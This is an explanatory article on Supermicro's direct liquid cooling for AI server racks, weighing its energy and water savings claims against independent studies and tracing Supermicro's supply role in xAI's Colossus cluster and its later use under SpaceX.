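# Supermicro's liquid-cooled AI racks and its part in xAI's Colossus

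## Why AI servers need liquid cooling, and what Supermicro sells

Supermicro, formally Super Micro Computer, Inc., is an American company that designs and builds servers, the computers used in data centers. Charles Liang, a Taiwanese-American engineer, founded it in 1993 with his wife, Sara Liu, and Wally Liaw, and still runs it as president and chief executive. The company builds most of its systems at its headquarters in San Jose, California, and also has factories in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia, according to Supermicro's *2025 Form 10K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator. Its best-known AI customer is Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), which put Supermicro machines into Colossus, its computing cluster in Memphis.

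The AI boom has made Supermicro a much larger company. Its net sales rose from $7.1 billion in fiscal 2023 to $15.0 billion in 2024 and $22.0 billion in 2025, with each fiscal year ending on 30 June. For fiscal 2026, Supermicro (2026) reported preliminary sales of $39.1 billion, which its auditor had not yet reviewed. Most of its sales come from machines built around GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in training and running AI models. In fiscal 2025, sales in Supermicro's "GPU & Super Racks" category rose by $5.8 billion, or 52%, which implies a total of about $17 billion, more than three quarters of the company's sales.

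That category includes both liquid-cooled and air-cooled machines, so it does not show how large the liquid-cooled business is. The nearest figure is Supermicro's own number for factory capacity, which may differ from sales. In a 2026 press release, the company said it could make up to 3,000 racks a month, 2,000 of them liquid-cooled. A rack is a cabinet of servers with shared power, networking and cooling.

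### Who does what between chip and data center

Nvidia and AMD design the GPUs in Supermicro's servers. Nvidia also sells a board with eight GPUs already linked, and a machine built around that board is called an HGX server. The chip designers often supply reference designs for other companies to follow when they build around the chips. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, describes one called DSX that covers the whole data center, including cooling.

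A server maker such as Supermicro combines the GPUs with ordinary processors, memory, network cards, power supplies and a chassis. It mounts the servers in racks, cables them, tests them and ships them. Supermicro gives some of this work to outside firms. Ablecom, which Liang's brothers run, coordinates the manufacture of chassis, and its affiliate Compuware makes many of the power supplies. Purchases from the two came to 3.3% of Supermicro's cost of sales in fiscal 2025. The AI company or cloud provider that buys the racks supplies the building, the electricity and the equipment that releases the heat outdoors.

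Competing server makers can buy the same Nvidia board, so they have few ways to stand out. They can ship sooner after a new chip appears, pack the chips more densely, cool them better or charge less. Supermicro tells investors that it works closely with Nvidia, AMD and Intel so that its designs are ready when their chips are. In June 2025, more than half of its 6,238 employees worked in research and development.

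Liquid cooling shifts some of the installation work from the customer to the server maker. A customer can put an air-cooled server in any rack that has enough power and cold air. A liquid-cooled server also needs pipes that fit the rack's pipework, pumps to circulate the coolant, and a supply of water to carry the heat away. In its annual report, Supermicro argues that liquid cooling therefore requires "rack-scale integration of the power and cooling infrastructure", and it manufactures the pipework and pumping units itself. Supermicro has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible because workers don't have to make joints on the data center floor if the factory has already assembled and tested them. The product becomes a rack-scale system, meaning a rack that one company designs, assembles, tests and sells as a unit.

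In fiscal 2025 Supermicro began selling servers, storage, cooling, networking, software and services together as Data Center Building Block Solutions (DCBBS). Customers still have to find a building and a power supply, but they can buy nearly everything inside the building from Supermicro.

### Why the heat outgrows air

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, because the chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. A processor computes by switching billions of transistors on and off, and each switch pushes a little charge through material that resists it, which warms the silicon. Some current also leaks through transistors that are not switching. A very small part of the energy leaves as signals along cables and becomes heat at the other end.

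If heat stays in a chip, the chip slows down before anything breaks. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, automatically adjusts its clock speed according to its temperature and workload (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, *Cooling Matters*, 2025).

The amount of air or water needed to carry the heat away follows from one formula:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Heat removed is measured in kilowatts and mass flow in kilograms per second. Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of the fluid by one degree, about 4.18 kilojoules for water and 1.005 for air. The temperature rise is how much the fluid warms between entering and leaving.

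Take 64 H100s, each drawing its maximum of 700 watts. That is the number in one Colossus rack, which holds eight servers with eight GPUs each, according to Electronic Design's *Liquid Cooling Dials Down AI Supercomputer Heat* (2024). Together they give off 44.8 kW. If the fluid may warm by 10 °C:

- Water: 44.8 ÷ (4.18 × 10) = 1.07 kg a second, or about 64 liters a minute.
- Air: 44.8 ÷ (1.005 × 10) = 4.46 kg a second. A cubic meter of air weighs about 1.2 kg, so this is 3.7 cubic meters a second.

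If the water warms by 10 °C, cooling one cabinet would take about as much water as half a dozen kitchen taps supply. Air warming by the same amount would need roughly 3,500 times the volume, enough to fill a 90-square-meter apartment every minute, and all of it would have to pass through the cabinet. Letting the water or air warm by 20 °C instead would halve the flow needed but wouldn't change the ratio.

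Processors, memory, networking and power supplies give off heat too, not just the GPUs. Latif and colleagues ran a stress test on a liquid-cooled server with eight H100s and measured an average draw of 6.99 kW. The GPUs' combined rated maximum is 5.6 kW. Eight such servers would give off about 56 kW, a quarter more than the example.

Air can still cool H100s. Latif and colleagues also tested an air-cooled server, and its GPUs reached 72 °C and kept working. Operators can also keep using air by putting fewer servers in each rack, though this takes more floor space and longer cables. Liquid cooling is therefore optional for that generation of chip, but much less so for the racks that have followed. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate of up to 130 kW per rack for next-generation AI data centers, nearly 19 times the 2021 level,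 and notes that projections of 500 to 600 kW are becoming common. At 130 kW and a 10 °C rise, a rack needs almost 11 cubic meters of air a second. Even spread over the whole front of a typical cabinet, that air would move at about 9 meters a second, and it would move faster between components.

A fan's power draw also rises with the cube of its speed, so pushing three times as much air through the same server takes about 27 times the power.

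### Air, cold plates and immersion

In an air-cooled server, fans blow room air over finned metal blocks on the chips, and the building's air conditioning cools the room. Any technician can work on the server, and it contains no liquid to spill. Operators can extend air cooling with a rear-door heat exchanger, a radiator on the back of the rack that cools the air as it leaves, but the fans inside the servers still have to move the air.

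Direct liquid cooling (DLC), the method Supermicro sells, brings the coolant to the chip. Liquid flows through a cold plate, a metal block fixed to the chip, and returns to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU pumps the liquid and transfers its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger. The coolant is mostly water. Nvidia's current mixture is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, and Parker says it enters at 45 °C and leaves at roughly 55 °C, the same 10 °C rise as in the example. Glycol lowers the specific heat slightly, so the flow has to be a few percent higher than for pure water.

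Most DLC servers keep some fans because only the hottest parts have cold plates. Latif and colleagues tested a liquid-cooled server with four fans against an air-cooled one with eight, and air still cooled the liquid-cooled server's memory and storage. Parker writes that Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, has no fans.

Immersion cooling submerges the whole server in fluid. It takes heat from every component and needs no fans, but it requires either specially designed boards or a fluid that will not react with the electronics, according to Electronic Design. Repairs are also awkward because a technician has to lift the wet server out of a tank. A server with cold plates looks much like an ordinary one, which helps explain why cold plates are more widely used.

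Liquid cooling has drawbacks that air cooling does not. Water mixed with glycol conducts electricity, so a leak onto a powered board can destroy hardware worth far more than the plumbing. Metals in the loop can corrode, bacteria can grow, and debris can block the fine channels inside a cold plate, so operators add inhibitors, filter the coolant and test it. Retrofitting an older hall is harder than putting pipes in a new building, because the hall may have no water near its racks and no floor space for CDUs, and it usually has to keep its air conditioning for the parts that liquid does not reach.

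The energy saved by liquid cooling depends on the building and the climate. *The environmental impact, carbon emissions and sustainability of computing* (2025), a paper on the computing behind ATLAS, a particle-physics experiment at CERN, cites savings of 15–20% of a data center's total energy from adding direct liquid cooling to a conventional air-cooled room. It cautions that an efficient modern building in a mild climate may save little by switching.

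Much of the saving comes from using warm water. A building that must deliver cold air usually runs chillers, large refrigeration machines. Cold plates work well with water at 30 °C or more, which can often shed its heat outdoors without a chiller. Zhang and colleagues simulated both methods for 57 cities in 19 climate zones and found that, at typical temperatures, liquid used 25–56% less energy for cooling than air did. Water entering the rack at 33 °C needed almost no chiller time in any climate zone if the building evaporated water to reject its heat. With dry coolers, outdoor radiators that consume no water, the water had to enter at 49 °C to achieve the same result.

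### What PUE leaves out

The industry usually measures a data center's energy efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that no electricity went to cooling, lighting or losses in the power supply. At 1.5, the building uses another half a watt for every watt of computing. Zhang and colleagues calculate that liquid-cooled data centers could reach 1.07–1.08 today if they avoid chillers and use very efficient power equipment.

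PUE's weakness is that its denominator counts server fans as computing, because they draw their power inside the server. Latif and colleagues point out that these fans "skew PUE as typically measured". Replacing them with liquid cooling reduces the data center's electricity use, but the saving comes out of the part that PUE treats as useful work.

Their stress-test figures show how far this can go. The air-cooled server drew 8.16 kW at full load and the liquid-cooled one 6.99 kW. Suppose a data center has 1,000 of the air-cooled servers and uses another 20% for cooling and power losses (an assumption, chosen for round numbers), and then replaces them all with liquid-cooled ones:

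| | Computing load | Building's overhead | Total | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled servers | 8.16 MW | 1.63 MW | 9.79 MW | 1.20 |
| Liquid-cooled, overhead falls in proportion | 6.99 MW | 1.40 MW | 8.39 MW | 1.20 |
| Liquid-cooled, overhead unchanged | 6.99 MW | 1.63 MW | 8.62 MW | 1.23 |

The site uses 14% less electricity in the middle row, though its PUE stays the same, and 12% less in the last row, though its PUE gets worse.

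Fans probably do not explain the whole power gap between the two servers. When Latif and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Mistral-7B, the air-cooled server drew 1,084 watts more than the liquid-cooled one, and the GPUs accounted for only 155 of those watts. The other 930 or so came from elsewhere in the server, which fits their explanation that the fans were working hard. But the servers also had different main processors, with 64 cores in the air-cooled one and 48 in the other, and nobody metered the fans separately. The lead author works for Johnson Controls, which sells cooling equipment. The accounting problem exists whatever the exact figure, because any power a server's fans draw is counted as computing power in the ratio.

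PUE can also be misleading when choosing a coolant temperature. Warmer coolant reduces the chillers' work, which lowers PUE. But it also makes the chips warmer, so they leak more current and draw more power, and PUE counts that extra power as computing too. Using measurements from current GPUs, Zhang and colleagues found that the temperature that minimized total energy use was lower than the one that minimized PUE. With evaporative cooling, the best water temperature was 31 °C in Hong Kong but only 21 °C in San Francisco, where the outside air is cool enough that warmer water saves little energy.

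This bears on Nvidia's case for coolant at 45 °C. Parker writes that the processors still run at full performance at that temperature. That may well be true, but Zhang and colleagues consider it unclear whether Rubin GPUs draw the same power with water that warm as with cooler water. If they draw more, an operator could report an excellent PUE and still pay for more electricity than cooler water would have required.

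## How Supermicro's racks remove heat, and how much energy they save

*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) gives the fullest public description of a Supermicro liquid-cooled rack. Kennedy's tour appeared in October 2024 on ServeTheHome, a site that reviews server hardware. He had already examined a prototype of the server and replaced a pump in a Supermicro CDU, so he is a good source on the parts and how they fit together. His account is less reliable on whether the rack is better than competitors' racks, because Supermicro sponsored the article, as he discloses, and Elon Musk's team approved it.

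### From the chip to the outdoor air

A Colossus rack holds eight servers, each about 18 cm tall, with a coolant distribution unit (CDU) at the bottom. Inside each server, one tray holds an Nvidia board with eight H100 GPUs, and another holds the two main processors. Supermicro's cold plates cover both kinds of chip.

Cold plates also cover four PCIe switches, the chips that route data between processors, GPUs and network cards. Kennedy writes that nearly every server of this type uses the same four Broadcom switches, usually on a separate board. Supermicro built them into the motherboard and made a custom cold plate for them. He saw this in the prototype, because the servers in Memphis were training models and nobody could open one.

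Coolant reaches each server through a manifold, a pipe with several outlets, that sits in its own thin slot at the front of the rack. Taller manifolds at the sides of the rack feed these front ones, with blue fittings on the cool side and red on the warm. The warmed coolant runs back to the CDU, which passes its heat to the building's water. The two liquids stay separate because the coolant's chemistry has to suit the metals, tubes and seals it touches. Each CDU has spare pumps and power supplies, so a technician can replace a failed one while the rack keeps running.

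The building's water carries the heat outside. According to Kennedy, chillers there cool the water just enough for it to be used again. He gives no water temperatures, so the tour doesn't show how much refrigeration Colossus needed.

To repair a server, a technician unclips the hoses with one hand and slides out the faulty tray, leaving the chassis in the rack.

The servers still had fans because their memory, power supplies and network cards had no cold plates. The fans drew in room air and pushed it out through a rear-door heat exchanger, so each rack added almost no heat to the room and xAI could avoid installing huge air handlers. Rear doors also removed heat from the racks of storage, ordinary processors and network switches, which were cooled entirely by air. Kennedy thought liquid-cooled switches were "desperately needed".

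He calls the server "unmatched in the industry" because, he says, Supermicro designed it for liquid cooling from the start, while rivals added cold plates to air-cooled machines. He had handled most of the H100 servers then on the market, and the cold plate on the PCIe switches is a real difference. But he gives no measurements of heat captured, power used or breakdowns for any of the servers, and Supermicro was paying. His claim is best read as an experienced reviewer's opinion of the servers available in 2024.

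### From 64 H100s to 250 kilowatts

Supermicro (2025) announced its second generation of liquid cooling, DLC-2, in May 2025. It puts cold plates on memory and voltage regulators as well as processors, GPUs and PCIe switches, so the server needs fewer and slower fans. Vertical manifolds free rack space for more servers. The coolant can enter at up to 45 °C, and the CDU inside the rack can remove 250 kW.

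The company also says DLC-2 captures up to 98% of the heat, but its sources differ on what that percentage covers. The launch announcement applies it to a whole rack. Supermicro's *Superior Cooling Reduces Power, Water, Noise, and Space*, a product page, applies it in one place to "mission-critical components" and in another to the system. If liquid removes 98% of the heat from a whole 250 kW rack, the air has to remove only 5 kW. But if the figure covers only the parts with cold plates, the air must also remove all the heat from the rest of the rack.

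Racks of that size are already in production. On its August 2026 earnings call, Supermicro (2026) said that most of its liquid-cooled production lines now support 250 kW racks. By the formula for heat and flow, with the coolant warming by 10 °C:

250 ÷ (4.18 × 10) = 5.98 kg of water a second

That is about 360 liters a minute through one cabinet, more than five times the flow for 64 H100s.

Some racks need more cooling than a CDU at the bottom of the rack can provide. In June 2026 Supermicro (2026) described a system for scientific computing, based on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL4, with 362 kW per rack. Its CDUs stand in the row beside the racks, and each serves several racks. Supermicro's *Data Center Building Block Solutions* (2025), a brochure, lists a row unit of 1.8 MW, enough for seven racks at 250 kW, and the product page now lists 5 MW. Sharing a CDU saves space in every rack, but a fault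 in a shared CDU can affect all the racks it serves. The brochure specifies one spare pump for the row unit, whereas the in-rack unit for standard cabinets has a full duplicate set of pumps.

Nvidia's NVL72 racks are a separate product line that links 72 GPUs into one machine, whereas the earlier eight-GPU servers could each work alone. Supermicro was shipping the GB300 version in volume by August 2026, and in September Supermicro (2026) announced that it was shipping the next version, Vera Rubin NVL72. The new rack has 18 thin trays, each with four Rubin GPUs and two Vera processors, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026).

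DCBBS, Supermicro's package for whole data centers, extends from the rack to the outdoor equipment. The brochure lists cooling towers and dry coolers of 1 to 50 MW, leak-detection software, and a service that converts air-cooled halls. According to StorageReview's *Supermicro Unveils DCBBS and DLC-2 to Power Liquid-Cooled AI Data Centers*, a customer can order a standard block of 256 servers and 2,048 GPUs with floor plans and parts lists.

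Supermicro sells a "sidecar" for halls with no water near their racks. It transfers the coolant's heat to the room's air, which lets owners install liquid-cooled servers in an old building quickly. But the building's air conditioning still has to remove all the heat, so they lose much of the energy that liquid cooling would otherwise save outside the server.

Supermicro's range still includes air cooling. In July 2026 the company expanded its rear-door heat exchangers to ten models, from 10 to 120 kW (Supermicro, 2026). They can work alongside cold plates or as a rack's main liquid cooling, according to StorageReview's *Supermicro Expands DCBBS Liquid Cooling With Ten Rear Door Heat Exchangers*.

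### Why 45 °C water helps, and where it doesn't

Heat flows by itself only from warmer things to cooler ones. On a 35 °C day, an outdoor radiator can cool water that returns from the servers at 55 °C, but it can't cool it to 25 °C. A chiller can, because its compressor forces heat from the cool water into the hotter air outside. If 45 °C water is cool enough for the servers, the compressor can stay off unless the weather is extreme.

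In *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026) at Stanford simulated a 2.1 MW data hall in Tampa, Florida, with two cooling plants, both using cold plates. One plant supplied water at 12 °C from a chiller and cooling tower, and drew 260 to 386 kW over several summer days. The other supplied water at 45 °C from a dry cooler, whose fans drew 8.6 to 17 kW. A good part of the energy savings credited to liquid cooling therefore depends on using warm water. The dry cooler could not have supplied water at 32 °C in a Tampa summer.

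How much of the year a data center can run without chillers depends partly on its climate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that with dry coolers and water entering the rack at 45 °C, data centers on 77% of the world's land could do without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year. With water at 40 °C, the share falls to 71%. Of the 57 cities they considered, Abu Dhabi would need the warmest water, at 50 °C.

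A heat exchanger also needs a temperature difference to work. Ko and colleagues assume 2 °C across the CDU, so building water at 45 °C cools the servers' coolant to 47 °C. If 45 °C is the limit at the rack, as it is for Nvidia's Rubin, the building has to supply slightly cooler water.

The summary of the DLC-2 announcement says warm water reduces the need for chillers, but the main text says it "eliminates the need for chilled water". The summary's claim is safer, because Nvidia's cooling director, whom Parker quotes, allows for running chillers during perhaps 1% of the year in some climates. An operator there saves most of the electricity that chillers would use but may still have to buy them.

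### How much energy the servers save

Supermicro has used the same figure, up to 40%, for several different energy savings. In an August 2024 white paper, it said liquid cooling could cut a site's electricity demand by up to 40%. Two months later, in an announcement carried by AIwire (2024), it claimed "up to 40% energy savings for infrastructure", which could mean the cooling equipment alone. When it launched DLC-2 in 2025, it claimed savings of up to 40% of data center power compared with air-cooled installations. The figure stayed the same even though the hardware had improved, which suggests it is a sales estimate more than a measurement of DLC-2.

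There is less independent evidence, but it is more specific. When Latif and colleagues trained eight AI models on each of their two servers, the liquid-cooled one drew 5.2 kW on average and the air-cooled one 6.2 kW, a saving of about 16%. The gap depended heavily on the workload. It was 85 watts for a video model that kept the GPUs 58% busy and 1,508 watts for one that kept them 97% busy.

Liquid-cooled GPUs also ran faster than air-cooled ones, but the gain was much smaller in real training than in a stress test. In the two-hour stress test, each liquid-cooled GPU did 17% more calculations per second, probably because the air-cooled ones ran hotter and slowed down. In real training the advantage was about 0.3%, and jobs finished 1.4% sooner on average.

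The experiment compared one pair of servers with different main processors, so 14 to 16% is only an indication of the server saving. Both servers also relied on water chilled to 20 °C, so the experiment did not test warm water.

### What the building adds

In the building, liquid cooling reduces the electricity used to cool the servers, which is already the smaller part of the site's electricity use. If cooling takes a fifth of the total (an assumption), the 25–56% cut in cooling energy that Zhang and colleagues modeled would save 5 to 11% of the site's electricity. They compared liquid cooling with a reasonably modern air-cooled plant that uses cold weather when it can.

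An old data center can save much more energy. In 2012 slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a 40% energy saving corresponds to a fall in PUE from 2.0 to 1.2. The data centers the laboratory had benchmarked had an average PUE of 1.83.

The two kinds of saving multiply, so it's possible to work out when 40% is within reach. The table takes the 14% server saving from Latif and colleagues' stress test and shows the PUE that the liquid-cooled building would have to achieve:

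| PUE of the air-cooled building | PUE needed if the servers save nothing | PUE needed if the servers save 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 1.8 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | impossible | 1.05 |
| 1.4 | impossible | impossible |

The impossible cases would need a PUE below 1.0. Even a liquid-cooled building with a PUE of 1.07, which Zhang and colleagues consider achievable today, would save 40% only if it replaced an air-cooled building with a PUE of at least 1.53. Many older sites are that inefficient, but a company choosing between two new buildings should expect a smaller saving.

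Supermicro's worked example has the same weakness, because most of the saving it claims comes from pairing the air-cooled servers with a much less efficient building. The 2024 white paper says a cluster of 8,192 H100s needs a data center of more than 15 MW with air cooling and less than 10 MW with liquid cooling. That many GPUs fill 1,024 servers, which would draw 8.4 MW with air and 7.2 MW with liquid, based on Latif and colleagues' stress-test figures. The air-cooled site therefore needs about 1.8 times the power its servers draw, and the liquid-cooled site about 1.4 times. Networking, storage and spare capacity explain part of both ratios.

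In Ko and colleagues' Tampa simulation, warm-water cooling cut the site's total energy by 37.9%, close to Supermicro's figure, and lowered its PUE from 1.43 to 1.25. If the servers used the same power either way, the lower PUE would save only 13%. The servers must therefore also have used about 29% less power, because only the air-cooled version has server fans in this model. Latif and colleagues measured a difference of only 14% between real servers, which would reduce the total saving to roughly 25%.

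The simulation also assumes that 20% of the servers' heat goes into the room, far more than Supermicro says is the case with DLC-2, which makes liquid cooling look worse. It keeps the processors' power constant however warm the coolant is, which favors warm water. The team checked its code closely against another simulation, but not against a working data center.

For a site with a decent air-cooled building, an energy saving of about 15 to 25% looks more realistic than 40%. Nobody outside Supermicro appears to have published a metered before-and-after comparison of one of its large installations, which would be better evidence than any of these estimates.

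### Water

Cold plates circulate coolant in a closed loop, so they don't consume water, but outdoor cooling towers evaporate water to shed heat. Zhang and colleagues estimate that liquid-cooled sites with such towers use between 0.38 and 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing, with a median of 1.2. At the median, a 250 kW rack at full load would evaporate about 7,300 liters a day.

Parker puts water use at conventional sites with cooling towers at 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or about 1.1 liters per kilowatt-hour. This is almost the same as Zhang and colleagues' median for liquid-cooled sites. An operator who installs cold plates but keeps the towers may save little water, whereas dry coolers bring consumption close to zero.

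Supermicro claims that DLC-2 cuts a data center's water use by up to 40% and attributes this to warmer coolant, which makes chillers unnecessary. Removing a chiller saves water because its compressor produces heat that the cooling tower also has to remove by evaporation. With the chiller efficiency that Ko and colleagues assume, that extra heat is 18% of the load, so removing it would cut water use by about 15%. Servers that draw 14% less power would bring the saving to around 27%. The rest of the 40% would have to come from cooling without evaporation for part of the year.

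Supermicro's hybrid towers can run wet or dry. Zhang and colleagues found that spraying water only when the outdoor air is above 10 °C, instead of above 1 °C, cut median water use by 32%. A threshold of 20 °C cut it by 70%. So a 40% cut in water use is quite believable for a hybrid tower in a temperate place, though more of the saving would come from the tower's controls than from the racks.

Saving water does not always require more energy. Dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature that Zhang and colleagues modeled, partly because it has no spray pumps to run. Evaporative cooling is most often the more efficient choice in hot, dry regions, where it also uses the most water and water is often scarce. The analyst brief *Supermicro Direct Liquid Cooling DLC-2* (Sinclair, 2025) recommends dry coolers where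 water is limited. Supermicro's own dry cooler can spray water to pre-cool the incoming air in hot weather, so a buyer in a desert would need to ask how often it sprays before assuming it will use no water.

### How much of the design is still Supermicro's

In the H100 rack, Nvidia supplied the GPU board and Supermicro designed most of what surrounded it, including the motherboard, trays, cold plates, manifolds and CDU. Supermicro has less to design in an NVL72 rack because Nvidia's design covers the whole cabinet, including how many GPUs go in a tray and how all 72 connect.

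박 (2026) reports in *슈퍼마이크로, 엔비디아 '베라 루빈' AI 서버 출하*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, that Liang says Supermicro designs and builds every component for Vera Rubin, from the cold plate to the cooling tower. The claim is plausible for the cooling parts, which the company has made for years. But a cold plate for a Rubin tray has to fit Nvidia's chips and meet Nvidia's temperature limits, and other makers of the same rack face the same constraints.

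In 2024, Kennedy praised Supermicro for designing a server around liquid cooling while its rivals adapted air-cooled ones. Rubin also removes that advantage, since every company that builds it starts from Nvidia's fully liquid-cooled design.

Supermicro has more freedom in the eight-GPU servers, which continue in the Rubin generation, and in the equipment outside the rack. Specialists also compete there. According to Parker, Motivair, a cooling company owned by Schneider Electric, has aligned its work with Nvidia's product plans for nearly a decade.

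## How the racks became Colossus, and who supplied them

xAI built the first Colossus cluster out of eight-GPU servers, with eight servers to a Supermicro rack. Kennedy found the racks standing in groups of eight, each group with its own networking equipment, inside data halls of about 25,000 GPUs. Four halls were running by the time of his tour.

| Unit | GPUs in each | Units needed for 100,000 GPUs |
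|---|---|---|
| Server | 8 | 12,500 |
| Rack | 64 | about 1,560 |
| Group of eight racks | 512 | about 195 |
| Hall | about 25,000 | 4 |

The figure for a hall is probably rounded, since 49 groups would make 25,088 GPUs. The table also assumes that every GPU rack is as dense as Supermicro's, and it leaves out the racks of storage, switches and ordinary processors. Those processors prepare data, which frees the GPUs for training. Almost every storage server Kennedy saw was also a Supermicro machine, running other companies' software.

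### The network

When many GPUs train one model, they split the work and must combine their results before starting the next step. A board inside each server links the eight GPUs there. Data for GPUs in other servers has to cross the cluster's network, where one slow connection can keep thousands of GPUs waiting.

Each server has nine Ethernet links of 400 gigabits a second, or 3.6 terabits a second in total. Eight of the links serve one GPU each. The ninth serves the main processors through a separate set of switches, so their traffic doesn't compete with the GPUs'. Together, the 12,500 servers need 112,500 links, not counting cables between switches. Workers cut each fiber to length and labeled it.

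Nvidia supplied the network cards and Spectrum-X, its version of Ethernet for AI clusters, which steers data around congestion. On its web page *xAI Colossus*, Supermicro also names Spectrum-X as the technology connecting the 100,000 GPUs. Many supercomputers use more specialized networks such as InfiniBand, and Kennedy calls xAI's choice of Ethernet "a really bold move". He argues that Ethernet can scale because the internet already depends on it. That is a weak argument, because a web page can load a little late without harm, while late data in a training cluster can hold up 100,000 processors. The cluster was already training models when he visited, which is stronger evidence that Ethernet can scale.

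### Batteries and the 122-day build

Training in step also makes electricity demand rise and fall quickly, because the GPUs draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results. At their rated maximum, 100,000 H100s draw 70 MW. Assuming that draw fell by a fifth during each exchange, demand would drop by 14 MW and recover within moments.

Kennedy reports that these swings, some lasting only milliseconds, strained the installation until the team put Tesla Megapacks (very large batteries) between the power supply and the computers. The batteries charge when demand dips and discharge when it jumps. They don't generate electricity, so the site still needs a supply that covers its average use.

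SpaceX says in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it brought the first cluster online in the often-quoted 122 days by converting an existing factory and reusing its shell. The crews still had to install power, water pipes, racks and cabling, and Kennedy watched some of that work on an earlier visit. SpaceX compares the 122 days with about two years for a new 100 MW data center on an empty site. The comparison favors Colossus, because builders on an empty site also have to put up the building.

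Racks that arrived assembled and tested must have saved some time, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. Kennedy credits "a surge of experts building the systems together".

### Who supplied the first cluster

Supermicro shared the work with Dell. In June 2024 Michael Dell, Dell's chief executive, wrote on X that his company was building an "AI factory" with Nvidia for xAI. *Nvidia and Dell shares rise on news of ‘AI factory’* (Thomson, 2024) reports that a Dell spokesperson confirmed xAI would use Dell's XE9680 servers. Musk replied that Supermicro would provide servers as well. He also said that "Dell is assembling half of the racks" (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Dell, Super Micro Computer shares surge after Musk comments*, 2024).

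Dell's role is confirmed, but the figure of half the racks comes only from Musk, who was describing work in progress. Woo Jin Ho, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expected Supermicro to supply the other half. No published count shows how many racks each company delivered.

Dell and Supermicro may have supplied equal numbers of racks but different numbers of GPUs, because their racks may not have held the same number. Ho valued the order at $3 billion for 100,000 GPUs, assuming $1 million a rack. That implies 3,000 racks with about 33 GPUs each, roughly half as many per rack as Kennedy saw. If Dell's racks held 32 GPUs and Supermicro's held 64, an even split of racks would give Supermicro two thirds of the GPUs. If all the racks held 64, each company would have supplied about 780 racks and 50,000 GPUs.

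Kennedy's tour confirms that Supermicro's racks were installed and working, but it doesn't show how supply was split between Supermicro and Dell. His article, which Supermicro sponsored, calls the Supermicro rack the "basic building block" of Colossus and never mentions Dell. Its title makes the narrower claim that Supermicro "helped build" the cluster.

Liang publicized the connection in July 2024, before the cluster opened, by thanking Musk on X for bringing liquid cooling to large data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's liquid-cooled 'Gigafactory' AI data centers get a plug* reported that Supermicro would cool both xAI's cluster and one at Tesla. Liang gave no rack count for either cluster.

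The evidence on later orders is thinner. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro to help Musk scale xAI supercomputer to a million GPUs* repeats an earlier report that Musk had moved $6 billion of server orders from Supermicro to its competitors because of Supermicro's financial problems. In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that Dell was close to a deal worth more than $5 billion to sell xAI servers with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Both figures come from press reports and may partly describe the same business, so adding them could count some orders twice.

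In December 2024 Liang announced that Supermicro would support the expansion of Colossus to more than a million GPUs by setting up "local operations/production, validation, service and support" in Memphis. There is little sign of a Supermicro factory there. Liang did not mention Memphis when he listed the company's main manufacturing sites in Supermicro's *Q4 FY '26 Business Update Call* in August 2026. Supermicro could still have service staff in Memphis, which would fulfill part of the promise.

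### Colossus under SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 and now pays for its data centers. According to SpaceX's June prospectus, Colossus and a newer site, Colossus 2, together provide about 1.0 GW of computing power, and the next phase of Colossus 2 will add 400 MW. SpaceX brought the first cluster at Colossus 2 online in 91 days.

The original Colossus has grown to more than 220,000 GPUs, a mix of H100s, H200s and about 30,000 GB200s, according to Saleem (2026) in *SpaceX Awards Foxconn A Part In A Huge $52 Billion Order*. Saleem puts Colossus 2 at more than 550,000 GB200s and GB300s. Dividing 1.0 GW by the GPUs at both sites gives about 1.3 kW per GPU, which is plausible once the rest of each server is included.

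Growth has continued since then. In September, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the 660,000 additional GPUs would bring the total to nearly 1.44 million. Hsiao (2026) reported in *SpaceX is reportedly building AI data centers faster than anyone* that by November the research firm SemiAnalysis thought SpaceX might be the world's fastest data center builder.

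SpaceX now rents much of this capacity to other AI companies, including direct competitors. Fortune (2026) reports that it leased the original site to Anthropic because demand for Grok, xAI's own model, was too weak to use the site's full capacity. Saleem describes further deals with Google and Reflection, an AI company with Pentagon links.

| Customer | Site | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Both | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 |
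| Google | Mainly Colossus 2 | $920 million a month for the equivalent of 110,000 GPUs |
| Reflection | Colossus 2 | $6.3 billion |

SpaceX also keeps capacity for itself, and its prospectus says that Colossus 2 will train the next model, Grok-5.

Saleem places Anthropic only at the original Colossus. SpaceX's filing is the better source, and according to a passage quoted in cachecow's Hacker News discussion *SpaceX S-1*, the contract covers both sites. On 28 May Musk denied that SpaceX had made a long-term lease commitment, as Konduparty reported for The American Bazaar. His denial is hard to reconcile with payments running to May 2029, unless the parties can end the contract early.

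The rents help explain why SpaceX keeps buying racks. At Google's rate, 72 GPUs bring in about $600,000 a month. An NVL72 rack costing $4 million, the price Saleem gives, would earn back its purchase price in under seven months, before electricity, buildings and other costs.

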